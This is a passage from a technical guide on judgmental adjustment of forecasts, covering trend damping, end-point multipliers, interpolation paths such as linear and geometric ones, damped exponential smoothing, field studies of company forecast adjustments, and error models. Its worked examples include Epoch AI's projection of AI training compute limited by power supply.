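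Experiments confirm that people underestimate accelerating growth. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, asked over 400 people to continue one accelerating curve each. Their forecasts fell short of the curve, and the gap widened with each period ahead. Harvey and Reimers also describe a 1983 study in which Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups underestimated the rise, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, did so much less, which suggests that familiarity with fast growth reduces the error.

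The wording and presentation of a question also affect the answer. Harvey and Reimers found that people made higher forecasts when a chart was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "loss", and the difference grew with the horizon. Harvey and Bolger found in 1996 that people flatten trends more when forecasting from a table than from a graph. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking the question in several ways and combining the answers. None of these experiments compared asking for a level with asking for a growth rate, so the case for asking for a growth rate rests on the arithmetic above. Asking this way removes the need to compound mentally, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about growth.

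### Why people flatten trends

Underestimating exponential growth is part of a wider pattern called trend damping. When people extend a series by eye, they usually make the trend flatter than the data imply, so their forecasts are too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. The traditional explanation is that they start from the latest value and don't move far enough from it.

Harvey and Reimers tested this explanation in three online experiments. In the first, people saw 50 periods of invented sales figures and forecast the next eight, for curves that ranged from flattening to accelerating. Their forecasts were too low for most of the steeper curves, as expected, but too high for those already flattening. In the second, the trends were straight lines and people earned extra for accuracy. They made the steepest lines too flat. They also made the shallowest too steep, which they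 could not have done if they always moved too little from the latest value.

People also forecast higher values for the same line when the other lines in the session were steep than when they were shallow. To find out whether the other lines fully explained the errors, Harvey and Reimers gave each participant in the third experiment only one line. People still forecast too little growth for straight and accelerating trends, and too much for flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people learn from experience how fast things usually grow, and pull every forecast towards that rate.

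On this view damping is often sensible. Populations, tumours and the use of new technologies tend to grow in an S-shape, quickly at first and then more slowly as they run short of room or resources, so a trend fitted to the early years will overshoot. In laboratory experiments, the formula that generates the series continues the trend unchanged, so any flattening counts as an error. Real trends continue less reliably. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built a statistical method that damps erratic trends and tested it on 1,001 series. It was more accurate than methods that extended the trend in a straight line, particularly for forecasts far ahead.

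This supports some damping on average, but it doesn't show how much a particular trend needs. Armstrong reports that Gardner and McKenzie's method called for damping in 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only 20% of the annual ones, which long-range forecasters mostly use. Forecasters may also base their sense of normal growth on the wrong series. Someone who has spent the morning on slow-growing products will probably set too low an end-point for a fast-growing one in the afternoon.

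Many statistical methods already damp growth, so a forecaster who damps their output risks doing it twice. One simple way to damp a growth rate is to multiply it by a fixed factor every year. With a factor of 0.9, growth of 30% becomes 27% the next year and 24.3% the year after.

| Damping factor | Level in year five | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no damping) | 371 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 271 | 0.73 |
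| 0.8 | 210 | 0.57 |

If the software has used a damping factor of 0.9 and the forecaster then applies m = 0.6 from a general feeling that growth slows, the year-five forecast falls to 163. That is average growth of about 10% a year, which the forecaster may not have meant to predict. The forecaster should check whether the baseline is already damped before setting an end-point.

### Forecasting the furthest point first

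Most people who forecast several periods by judgement start with the nearest and work outwards. Setting an end-point means forecasting the furthest period first. Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, tested whether the order matters. They expected it to, because people seem to base each forecast on the one before. If each step adds an independent random error of the same typical size, the typical error in the fifth forecast is √5, or about 2.2, times that of a single step. Forecasting period five first avoids this accumulation, and the end-point then constrains the forecasts for the earlier periods.

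In each of two experiments, 120 students at University College London looked at graphs of 35 data points and clicked where they thought the next five would be. Half forecast periods one to five in order. The other half began with period five, then worked either forwards from period one or backwards from period four. The first experiment used four kinds of artificial series: random values around a constant level, values that tended to stay near the previous one, a rising straight line with noise, and a seasonal wave. The second experiment left out the purely random series and used much noisier versions of the others.

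Starting with the furthest point made the fifth forecast more accurate for every kind of series that had a pattern. It improved some of the intermediate forecasts too, but not the first. With purely random series, the order made no difference.

Much of the gain came from less trend damping. The table gives the average slope of the five forecasts, in chart units per period.

| | True slope | Nearest first | Furthest first |
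|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line, first experiment | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Rising line, second experiment | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Seasonal wave, first experiment | −20.5 | −2.1 | −13.6 |
| Seasonal wave, second experiment | −60.5 | −11.4 | −22.6 |

For the rising line in the first experiment, starting at the end removed nearly all the damping. In the second experiment, people's forecasts still had only about half the slope of the trend, and the difference between the two groups' slopes was not statistically significant. People evidently distrust a trend when the data are noisy, whichever end they start from.

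Theocharis and Harvey suspect that people think harder about a distant point. Students took 7.0 seconds over their first forecast when it was for period five, and 4.4 seconds when it was for period one. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a harder question may simply take longer to answer.

A good end-point did not guarantee good forecasts for the years before it, and the method worked badly when the series curved over the forecast period. In the first experiment, the seasonal wave was about to rise to a peak and then fall. After placing the fifth point, most students filled the gap with a nearly straight line and missed the peak. Those who worked backwards did worse than those who worked forwards, because they started from the low final value and raised their forecasts too little. In the second experiment, Theocharis and Harvey started the forecasts at the top of the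 wave, so the section to forecast was almost straight, and the direction in which students worked no longer mattered.

These experiments are the closest available test of starting with the end-point, but the students had only a graph, with no statistical baseline to adjust and no contextual information about the data. The experiments also included no series that grew exponentially. Theocharis and Harvey think the method could help with adjustments, and point to Franses and Legerstee's finding that experts' adjustments were more accurate at distant horizons than at near ones. That finding is encouraging, but it does not come from a test of the order in which experts make adjustments.

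The experiments give a forecaster who already has to fill in several years a reason to judge the last one first, which takes a few seconds. It is not yet known whether this still helps when a baseline of 371 is on the screen.

### How conservative to be

*Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), the best-known defence of caution, tells forecasters to be conservative, which it defines as making forecasts consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. Many forecasters would say that an uncertain end-point should stay close to today's value. This fits the ordinary meaning of "conservative", which is to predict less change when uncertainty is high. Armstrong, Green and Graefe began with that meaning but replaced it because it led to contradictions. For example, if a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade, a forecast of unusually slow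 growth ignores what economists know about such reforms.

They derive 28 guidelines from this rule, and report that 102 of the 105 papers with relevant comparisons support them. Following a guideline reduced error by 31% on average. Several of the guidelines apply directly to setting an end-point, such as damping unstable trends and demanding evidence from anyone who claims that the past no longer applies.

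Armstrong and colleagues examined 20 annual series whose trend ran against what experts expected from its causes, such as a price that has been rising although production is getting cheaper. They report that leaving out the trend reduced the median error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead. This rule doesn't apply to the running example, because the forecaster expects growth to continue at a slower rate, so the causes and the trend still point in the same direction. If it did apply, the multiplier would be 100 ÷ 371, or 0.27.

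Multipliers above 1 also call for caution. Armstrong reviewed eight studies of methods that allow a trend to speed up or slow down. Allowing for such changes improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five. None of the studies examined situations in which a forecaster might expect this to help, so they are mainly evidence against projecting acceleration from the data alone.

The average of 31% is based on limited evidence. Seven of the 28 guidelines had no comparative evidence, and half of the 20 with a measured effect depend on a single paper. The guideline against unstructured adjustments has one of the largest effects, a 64% reduction in error. Goodwin's experiment with 48 people found the same improvement, but its structured adjustments were still less accurate than making no adjustment.

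A deeper problem is that "consistent with cumulative knowledge" is too vague to determine an end-point. Armstrong and colleagues say that damping would not be conservative for computer performance, because it had doubled roughly every two years for half a century and the causes seemed likely to persist. That is reasonable, but it means a forecaster can follow the rule by either extending a steep trend or flattening it, depending on what the forecaster believes about the causes. In the same working paper, Armstrong and colleagues treat no change in global temperature as the conservative forecast because they consider the evidence for dangerous warming weak. In doing so they dismiss the physics of greenhouse gases, which is the sort of causal knowledge forecasters are supposed to use under the rule. People who disagree about the causes can therefore choose different end-points and each call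 their own conservative.

The journal published several commentaries with the article. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accept the main ideas as advice for the average situation but object to applying them without looking at the data. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, point out that a forecast that stays close to experience will miss highly improbable events. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* supports several of the guidelines but warns that the word "conservative" may mislead.

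The rule is useful mainly for deciding when a forecast needs strong justification. A forecaster needs a strong reason to depart from a long, steady trend with well-understood causes, or to extend a short, erratic trend for many years. Neither case justifies applying a standard discount to growth.

### A worked case: the power-supply check

A simple check against physical limits can show that an end-point is absurd even when the trend behind it is real. Armstrong quotes Mark Twain's joke that the Lower Mississippi had lost 242 miles in 176 years, so in another 742 years it would be less than two miles long.

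A more serious example comes from a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable AI models developers will train with more than a given amount of computation. Some laws use such thresholds to decide which models need extra oversight. The projection first estimates the computation in the largest training run each year:

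largest run = investment in hardware × computation per second per dollar × length of the run

It then uses past data to estimate how many models there will be each year and how their training runs compare in size with the largest. The forecast is the number of models above a threshold. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. The number is 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one.

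The end-point here is the hardware cost of the largest run in 2030. Epoch AI's preliminary figures were about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Its researchers then checked whether the world could supply the electricity. They added up the computation for all the projected models, worked out how many of the best available chips would be needed to perform it in a year, and multiplied by the power each chip would use. The power totals for 2030 were too high, so they cut the two figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion.

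These cuts are end-point multipliers:

median scenario: m = 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67

aggressive scenario: m = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

After the cut, the median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030. Epoch AI expected data centres to have about 100 gigawatts for all AI work by then, up from 11 in 2024, and considered it feasible for training to use half. If power rises in proportion to investment, the original $300 billion implied about 75 gigawatts. Dividing the 50 that seemed feasible by the 75 required gives 0.67 again. The general formula for this kind of check is

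largest feasible m = resource available ÷ resource the baseline would need

A limit of this kind sets only a ceiling. Investment could fall well short of what the electricity supply allows, for example if AI proved less profitable than expected. The ceiling is also uncertain, because Epoch AI relied on estimates of future power supply and had to judge how much of it would go to training. By the break-even rule, cutting the forecast to $200 billion makes it more accurate if the true figure is below $250 billion.

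The baseline is less clear. Epoch AI started from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and said that the historical trend was roughly a tripling every year. Five years of tripling would give about $730 billion, not $300 billion. Reaching $300 billion by the start of 2030 takes growth of about 2.5 times a year, and reaching $200 billion takes 2.3 times. Measured against five full years of the stated trend, the multiplier is therefore 0.27 rather than 0.67. The dates may explain some of the gap between $730 billion and $300 billion, since four years of tripling gives $243 billion. Either way, 0.67 measures the power-supply correction, not how far the final figure departs from the historical trend, which is why a multiplier should be reported with its baseline.

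Epoch AI also collected separate forecasts from 13 members of its staff on 24 March 2025. Each gave a median and a 10th to 90th percentile range for the investment in the largest run in 2028, and for the number of models close in size to the largest run in 2027. The chosen scenarios passed roughly through the average answers. This agreement is limited support for the scenarios, because Epoch AI also used the forecasts to calibrate them, which made some agreement inevitable. The staff also knew the same data and probably shared some of the same errors. Their forecasts went no further than 2028, so they bear only indirectly on the figure for 2030.

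The correction affected the main result less than its size suggests. By 2030 even the reduced investment pays for training runs far above 10^26 operations, and the number of models above that threshold depends more on how many models developers produce and how computation is spread among them. The investment figure matters much more for a threshold of 10^28, which is closer to the largest runs. Before spending days on an end-point, a forecaster would do well to halve the multiplier, recalculate the final forecast and see whether anything changes that a user would care about.

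## Spreading the multiplier across the forecast period

Once the forecaster has settled on m = 0.6 for year five, years one to four still need multipliers of their own. Linear interpolation changes the multiplier by the same amount each period:

m(h) = 1 + (m − 1) × h ÷ H

Geometric interpolation changes it by the same percentage each period:

m(h) = m^(h/H)

In the running example, the linear multiplier falls by 0.08 a year, through 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68 to 0.60. The geometric multiplier falls by 9.7% a year, through 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66 to 0.60. A forecaster could also ignore the baseline between the end-points and draw a straight line from 100 to 223, which adds 24.6 units every year. The table gives the forecast for each year, with growth over the previous year in brackets.

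| Year | Baseline | Linear multiplier | Geometric multiplier | Straight line in the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130.0 (30%) | 119.6 (19.6%) | 117.4 (17.4%) | 124.6 (24.6%) |
| 2 | 169.0 (30%) | 142.0 (18.7%) | 137.8 (17.4%) | 149.1 (19.7%) |
| 3 | 219.7 (30%) | 167.0 (17.6%) | 161.7 (17.4%) | 173.7 (16.5%) |
| 4 | 285.6 (30%) | 194.2 (16.3%) | 189.8 (17.4%) | 198.2 (14.1%) |
| 5 | 371.3 (30%) | 222.8 (14.7%) | 222.8 (17.4%) | 222.8 (12.4%) |
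| Five-year total | 1,175.6 | 845.5 | 829.4 | 868.3 |

The geometric path is the easiest to explain, because one constant growth rate replaces another. On the linear path, growth immediately drops from 30% to 19.6% and then falls gradually to 14.7%.

Totals matter when someone has to buy materials or pay for the whole period. The three adjusted totals differ by at most 39 units, or less than 5%, but each is more than 300 units below the baseline total. With a multiplier of 0.6, it is therefore more useful to spend time on the end-point than on the path.

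A straight line in the level discards everything the statistical method forecast for the years in between, a drawback the table doesn't show. Suppose the baseline dips in year two, when a factory will close for refitting. Both multiplier paths keep the dip because they multiply the baseline, but a straight line from 100 to 223 removes it.

### Why the linear multiplier is always higher

The linear multiplier is above the geometric one at every date between today and H, whether m raises or lowers the forecast. To see why, write t for h ÷ H, the share of the forecast period that has passed. The second derivative of m^t with respect to t is

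(ln m)² × m^t

This is positive for any positive m other than 1, so the geometric path curves upwards. A curve of that kind lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. Both paths start at 1 and end at m, so the linear path is exactly that straight line, and for 0 < t < 1

1 + (m − 1)t > m^t

In the early years, the linear path makes smaller cuts than the geometric path when m is below 1, and larger increases when m is above 1. Halfway through the period, the linear multiplier is (1 + m)/2 and the geometric one is √m, so comparing these two values is a quick way to check whether the choice matters.

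| End-point multiplier | Linear, halfway | Geometric, halfway | Linear higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 15% |
| 10 | 5.50 | 3.16 | 74% |

The difference is clearest for large increases. Suppose the forecaster expects year five to reach three times the baseline, or 1,114. The linear multipliers are 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, and the forecast grows by 82% in the first year, then by 67%, 59%, 54% and 50%. The baseline grows by 30% a year, so the linear multipliers add 52 percentage points of growth in year one and only 20 in year five. The geometric path grows by 62% every year. A straight line from the current level to 1,114 would triple the quantity in year one.

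This happens because growth in any year depends on the ratio of successive multipliers:

growth factor in year h = (1 + g) × m(h) ÷ m(h − 1)

When the multiplier rises in equal steps, each step is a smaller proportion of the level already reached. A step of 0.4 is 40% of 1 but about 15% of 2.6. When the multiplier falls below 1 in equal steps, each step is a larger proportion of what is left. Growth therefore slows throughout a linear path in both cases. That is often plausible for a cut, but few reasons for raising a forecast would affect growth most in the first twelve months, because it takes time to build new factories and find new customers.

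For multipliers far from 1, the geometric path is the safer default unless the forecaster has a reason to expect the effect early. A statistical model of how baseline errors build up can also give grounds for choosing one path over another. Forecasts of a share, which cannot exceed 100%, may need another kind of path.

### Matching the path to the reason

The reason for an adjustment usually implies something about its timing as well as its size. The paths below all end at 0.6 but describe different events.

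| Reason for adjusting | Path | Multipliers, years 1 to 5 | Growth, years 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer has just left | Immediate step | 0.60 every year | −22%, then 30% | 705 |
| Growth will be slower from now on | Geometric | 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.60 | 17% every year | 829 |
| Users gradually switch to a substitute, and the switch ends by year five | S-shaped | 0.96, 0.86, 0.74, 0.64, 0.60 | 25%, 17%, 12%, 13%, 22% | 839 |
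| A shortage gets steadily worse | Linear | 0.92, 0.84, 0.76, 0.68, 0.60 | 20%, 19%, 18%, 16%, 15% | 846 |
| A limit starts to bind after year two | Delayed geometric | 1.00, 1.00, 0.84, 0.71, 0.60 | 30%, 30%, then 10% | 910 |

The totals now range from 705 to 910, a much wider spread than the one between the linear and geometric paths. If the timing of the cause is wrong, the total can be far off even when the end-point is right.

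Multiplying every year's baseline by 0.6, instead of interpolating to that multiplier, puts year one at 78, well below today's 100. Someone who only meant that growth would slow has then forecast a sudden loss of business.

For a delayed start, the multiplier stays at 1 until period s and then moves to m over the remaining periods. The geometric version is

m(h) = m^((h − s)/(H − s)) for h > s

An electricity limit like the one Epoch AI checked is probably of this kind, since a limited supply of power does not slow anyone down until demand approaches it. The delay makes the later adjustment much sharper, because growth then has to fall from 30% to 10% in a single year. A forecaster who finds that hard to believe should reconsider the date or the end-point.

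An S-shaped path starts slowly, moves fastest in the middle and settles at the end. One simple formula is

m(h) = 1 + (m − 1)(3t² − 2t³)

It suits a change that spreads through a group of users and then stops. In the example, growth dips to 12% in year three and recovers to 22% in year five, because nearly all the switching is over by then and the forecast again grows at close to the baseline rate.

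This differs from a case where the quantity itself follows an S-shape and levels off. If sales level off at 250 while the baseline keeps growing by 30% a year, the multiplier keeps falling by 23% a year for as long as the forecast lasts. A forecaster who expects saturation should therefore sketch the level of sales first, then divide it by the baseline to get the multipliers.

When two causes operate on different timetables, each can have its own path. Say that a customer worth 20% of sales has left and that slower growth will take off a further 25% by year five. The end-point multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as before, and the path is

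m(h) = 0.8 × 0.75^(h/5)

Year one comes out at 98, between the 78 of a full step and the 117 of the geometric path.

The end-point does not reflect events whose effects end before it. A strike in year two might have no effect on year five, so m would be 1 and interpolation would give no adjustment in any year. The forecaster has to correct year two separately.

### What happens after the last year

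People often need forecasts beyond the original horizon. Keeping the multiplier at 0.6 for year six, the obvious choice, doubles the growth rate only because the interpolation has ended. The baseline for year six is 483, so the adjusted forecast is 290, which is 30% above year five. Growth on the linear path had slowed to 14.7%.

A constant multiplier leaves the baseline's percentage growth rate unchanged. This is correct after the loss of a customer, where the remaining business can grow as before, but wrong when the reason for adjusting was slower growth.

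Extending the linear path doesn't solve the problem for long. The multiplier continues to 0.52 in year six, which gives 251 and growth of 12.7%. But it keeps falling by 0.08 a year until it reaches zero, at

h = H ÷ (1 − m) = 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 years

The forecast peaks at about 297 in year nine and then collapses. Extending the geometric path avoids both faults and keeps growth at 17.4%. Its abrupt change comes at the beginning instead, when growth drops from 30% last year to 17.4% this year.

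The cleanest remedy is to judge both the level at H and the growth rate from then on. If the forecaster expects 10% growth after year five, year six is 223 × 1.10 = 245, and dividing that by the baseline gives the year's multiplier, 0.51. This is worth doing before publishing the first five years, because an implausible year six is often a sign that the path up to year five was wrong too.

### Damping a trend without judgement

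Statistical methods can flatten a trend on their own, and the best-known way of doing so makes a useful rival to a judged end-point. Holt's exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series, ℓ, and its current trend, b, the amount it gains per period. It then adds b for every period ahead. The damped-trend method of Gardner and McKenzie shrinks each addition by a factor φ:

F(h) = ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b

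With φ = 1 this is Holt's straight line, and with φ = 0 there is no trend. In between, the forecast approaches a ceiling of

ℓ + b × φ ÷ (1 − φ)

The running example rose by 23 in the past year, so we set b = 23, with ℓ = 100 and φ = 0.9. The straight line reaches 215 in year five. The damped forecasts for the five years are 120.7, 139.3, 156.1, 171.2 and 184.8, and they approach a ceiling of 307. Dividing them by the straight-line forecasts gives multipliers of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.86. The reduction starts small and keeps growing after year five, so the forecasts don't jump at the horizon.

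The same formula with φ = 1.3 reproduces the baseline of 130, 169, ..., 371. Gardner and McKenzie allow values of φ above 1 but consider them probably dangerous in an automatic system. The baseline in the running example is much steeper than standard smoothing software would usually produce, which is one reason it needs such a large correction.

The software can choose φ, so the forecaster doesn't have to set it by judgement. It picks the φ and the weights on recent data that would have given the smallest squared errors in past one-step-ahead forecasts. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) proposes a model in which φ is the probability that the present trend survives into the next period. If φ is 0.9 for annual data, the trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years. A forecaster with a view about how long growth will last,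 rather than where it will end, could use this interpretation to check a fitted value.

On the 1,001 series of the original test, damping made little difference one or two steps ahead and more further out.

| Steps ahead | Mean percentage error, damped | Mean percentage error, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| Average over all steps | 16.2% | 18.1% |

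The median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8% overall, so the method helped mainly by preventing some very large overshoots. A commercial system in the same comparison, Lewandowski's FORSYS, damped every trend according to how noisy the series was. Its median errors were good, but it made some extremely large errors on series whose trends continued.

The figures for 12 and 18 steps come from monthly series, so they cover a year or a year and a half. Annual forecasts went up to six years ahead. In a subset with 20 annual series, the method damped only about a fifth of the trends, and the average error hardly changed. That low share may be a quirk of the small sample. When Gardner and McKenzie later fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition, 71% of the annual series received some form of damping, or 57% with a different way of setting the starting values.

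The method has continued to perform well. Gardner (2015) recalls an inventory system where switching to it from simple smoothing, which assumes no trend, cut stock investment by 7%, or $30 million. A 2008 review by Fildes and others, which the 2009 paper quotes, treated the damped trend as the benchmark for other methods to beat. Some current systems still choose the type of trend by horizon. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system built from several AI agents, uses a straight-line trend for housing forecasts four weeks ahead and a damped one for eight and 13 weeks.

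Newer methods are now more accurate on average than the damped trend. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, forecast 1,000 monthly series from the later M4 competition 18 months ahead. Automatic exponential smoothing, which can choose a damped trend, had 10% less error than a naïve forecast that repeats the last value with a seasonal correction. TimesFM-3, a large neural network that Google pretrained on many other series, had 14% less error than the naïve forecast, and the best competition entry had 17% less.

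However, neural network forecasts do not reliably stay level once a series has reached its ceiling. In the same study, some artificial series had grown along an S-curve and levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast for them fell to 128 after 48 steps, and two similar models also forecast a decline. Repeating the last value was far more accurate. Someone who knew why growth had stopped would have had good reason to override those forecasts.

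The damped trend uses past data to estimate how long trends in the series tend to last, so it can't reflect a power shortage or a new law that has yet to affect the figures. It is useful as a second baseline. If the damped forecast for year five is already close to the judged end-point, the forecaster's belief may be only a general expectation that trends fade, which the software can apply more consistently.

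### How company adjustments vary with the horizon

Two studies looked at whether company forecasters' adjustments get better or worse at longer horizons. They are the closest field evidence available, but neither involves interpolation to an end-point, and the longest horizon with published detail is a year.

Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, studied the Dutch pharmaceutical company Organon. Its head office sent monthly sales forecasts for the next 12 months to local experts in 37 countries, who could change them freely. The experts changed about 95% of the forecasts at every horizon. The table shows the median change in accuracy compared with the statistical forecast, where a plus sign means an improvement. Root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses.

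| Months ahead | Expert's forecast, root mean squared error | Expert's forecast, percentage error | Average of expert and model, root mean squared error | Average of expert and model, percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3% | −7.6% | +7.0% | +3.0% |
| 6 | −3.0% | −6.1% | +6.2% | +3.6% |
| 12 | −0.2% | −1.0% | +8.5% | +7.2% |

In the typical case, the experts made forecasts slightly less accurate at all 12 horizons, and did the least harm at 12 months. Franses and Legerstee conclude that adjustments do less harm at longer horizons, but the evidence for a steady improvement with distance is weak. At 11 months the experts still worsened the squared-error measure by 3.3%, so the good result is limited to the last month. That result is also based on at most 14 forecasts per product, compared with 25 for one month ahead.

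They also looked separately at products where a statistical test found that the expert had added something. For these products, the median improvement rose from 15% at one month to 23% at 12 months. Part of that rise may come from the selection, because there were fewer forecasts at the longer horizons and an expert would generally need a larger improvement to pass the test.

The forecasts for six months ahead mattered most to the company, and part of the experts' bonus depended on them. Franses and Legerstee believe the experts gave their own views too much weight at that horizon. They infer this from a regression of sales on the model's forecast and the expert's adjustment, in which the adjustment had its largest relative coefficient at six months. That inference is doubtful, because a large coefficient in such a regression would normally mean that the adjustment was informative.

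The averaging result is more robust. Taking the midpoint between expert and model improved median accuracy at every horizon and on both measures, although some very bad expert forecasts still lowered the mean. On a linear path, halving the adjustment in every year is the same as interpolating to a multiplier of (1 + m)/2, so the forecaster would aim for 0.8 instead of 0.6. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011), which studied the same kind of forecasts, found that the best combinations gave most weight to experienced experts who departed only modestly from the model, and that this held at all 12 horizons.

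In *Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 307,200 adjustments from eight business cases to see how successive adjustments changed as the date of sale approached. Forecasters made more adjustments nearer the sale, and these were larger and more often upward. Both early and late adjustments could reduce accuracy.

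An interpolated multiplier follows the reverse pattern. On the linear path to 0.6, the forecaster takes 10 units off year one and 149 off year five. The planners in these companies changed the nearest periods most, presumably because promotions and orders become known late. The same will happen to a five-year forecast. Each interpolated figure is a placeholder, and when year three is a few months away, people will have specific news about it and will probably want to raise the figure. The field record on upward adjustments is a good reason to ask them for evidence first.

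## Deriving the path and its uncertainty

Setting m = 0.6 implies a judgement about the baseline's error in year five. If the baseline's errors build up in a regular way, that judgement also implies something about years one to four, so the forecaster can derive the path instead of picking one. The same reasoning shows how uncertain each year's figure is. This method suits a forecaster who has a view about year five but no particular knowledge of the years before it. One who knows, for example, that a large customer will leave next March should build the path from that event.

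### From the end-point back to today

Let A(h) be the actual value in period h, and measure the baseline's deviation in natural logs:

d(h) = ln(A(h) ÷ B(h))

A deviation of zero means the baseline was exactly right, and −0.10 means the actual value was about 10% below it. The multiplier of 0.6 is a judgement that d(5) will be ln 0.6, or −0.511. Today's deviation, d(0), is zero.

Now suppose that each year brings a random shock that moves the quantity up or down by some percentage, and that the effect is permanent. The deviation is then a random walk:

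d(h) = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_h

The shocks are independent, average zero and have the same variance, s². If the deviation at H turns out to be ln m, the H shocks must add up to ln m. Nothing distinguishes one shock from another, so the expected value of each is an equal share, ln m ÷ H. Adding up the first h of them gives

expected d(h), given d(H) = ln m: (h ÷ H) × ln m

Taking exponentials turns this into m(h) = m^(h/H), the geometric path. In the running example, each year's expected shock is −0.102, which multiplies the forecast by 0.903.

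By the same argument, an additive error gives a linear path. If the proportional deviation, A(h) ÷ B(h) − 1, follows a random walk, each year takes an equal share of m − 1, and the multiplier falls by 0.08 a year. If the deviation in the units of the data follows a random walk instead, the year-five gap of 148.5 units builds up evenly, at 29.7 a year, and the forecasts are 100, 110, 131, 167 and 223. Growth then almost stops in year one and reaches 34% in year five, because 29.7 units is a large share of the quantity early on and a small share later. Shocks to a fast-growing quantity usually grow with it, which is a reason to work in logs.

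When the shocks do not all count equally, the equal-shares argument fails and the weight has to come from a covariance:

w(h) = Cov(d(h), d(H)) ÷ Var(d(H)), and m(h) = m^w(h)

This weight is the slope from regressing the deviation at h on the deviation at H. For a random walk, the two deviations share the first h shocks, so their covariance is hs². The variance at H is Hs², so the weight is again h/H.

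### Errors that fade and errors that build up

Some deviations fade. Unemployment may rise above its forecast in a bad year and then drift back. A simple model of this, called AR(1), keeps a fraction φ of last period's deviation and adds a new shock:

d(h) = φ × d(h − 1) + u_h

The variance of d(h) is s²(1 − φ^(2h)) ÷ (1 − φ²). By period H only φ^(H−h) of that deviation survives, and the later shocks have nothing to do with it, so the covariance is φ^(H−h) times the variance of d(h). Dividing by the variance at H gives

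w(h) = φ^(H−h) × (1 − φ^(2h)) ÷ (1 − φ^(2H))

Other deviations build up, because the error is in the growth rate and growth that slips below the baseline tends to stay there. Suppose the growth error itself follows a random walk that starts at zero. A growth shock at time j has had h − j periods to affect the level at h, and H − j periods to affect it at H. Treating time as continuous and summing the products over all j up to h gives a covariance proportional to h²(3H − h) ÷ 6. The variance at H is proportional to H³ ÷ 3, so

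w(h) ≈ h²(3H − h) ÷ (2H³)

The table gives the weights for H = 5, with the running example's forecasts in brackets.

| Year | Random walk | Fading error, φ = 0.5 | Persistent growth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (117) | 0.05 (127) | 0.06 (126) |
| 2 | 0.40 (138) | 0.12 (159) | 0.21 (152) |
| 3 | 0.60 (162) | 0.25 (194) | 0.43 (176) |
| 4 | 0.80 (190) | 0.50 (221) | 0.70 (199) |
| 5 | 1.00 (223) | 1.00 (223) | 1.00 (223) |
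| Five-year total | 829 | 924 | 877 |

With annual steps instead of continuous time, the exact weights for the growth error are 0.09, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.73, so the approximation is worst in year one.

The fading-error path makes little sense for this example. The forecast hardly grows in year five, then growth jumps to 68% in year six because the deviation halves. If errors fade quickly, a large error in year five must come mostly from shocks shortly before it, which a forecaster today seldom knows anything about. The model suits rates that return to a normal level. With φ = 0.8, the weights are 0.17, 0.34, 0.53 and 0.75, already fairly close to those of the random walk.

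The growth-error path looks much more like what people mean when they expect a trend to slow, with annual growth falling from 26% to 20%, 16%, 13% and 12%. It also extends sensibly beyond H. The weight k years after H is 1 + 3k ÷ (2H), so growth stays at 11.5%, whereas a constant multiplier makes it jump back to 30%.

This path assumes that growth matches the baseline today and then drifts away from it. If the baseline's growth rate is already wrong by a fixed amount, the deviation increases by the same amount every year and the geometric path is correct.

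If the baseline method has a record of past forecasts, its errors can help with the choice. The forecaster can divide the typical size of its log errors four years ahead by the typical size one year ahead. The ratio should be about 2 for a random walk, 1.2 for errors that fade with φ = 0.5, and 5.5 for a drifting growth rate. But ten years of annual data contain only two five-year forecasts that do not overlap, so the record will often be too short to settle the choice.

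### How uncertain each year is

The end-point is itself uncertain. Let t² be the variance of the judged log deviation at H. A forecaster who gives an 80% range can convert it with

t = ln(upper limit ÷ lower limit) ÷ 2.56

so a range of 172 to 288 for year five means t = 0.20.

Under the random walk, the deviation at h has two independent parts. One is the share h/H of whatever the final deviation turns out to be, which contributes (h/H)²t². The other is the wandering between the two ends. It is zero at both ends and largest halfway, and has variance s²h(H − h)/H. Together:

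variance at h = s²h(H − h) ÷ H + (h ÷ H)²t²

Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, give a formula for normally distributed errors that covers the other processes too. In the present notation it is

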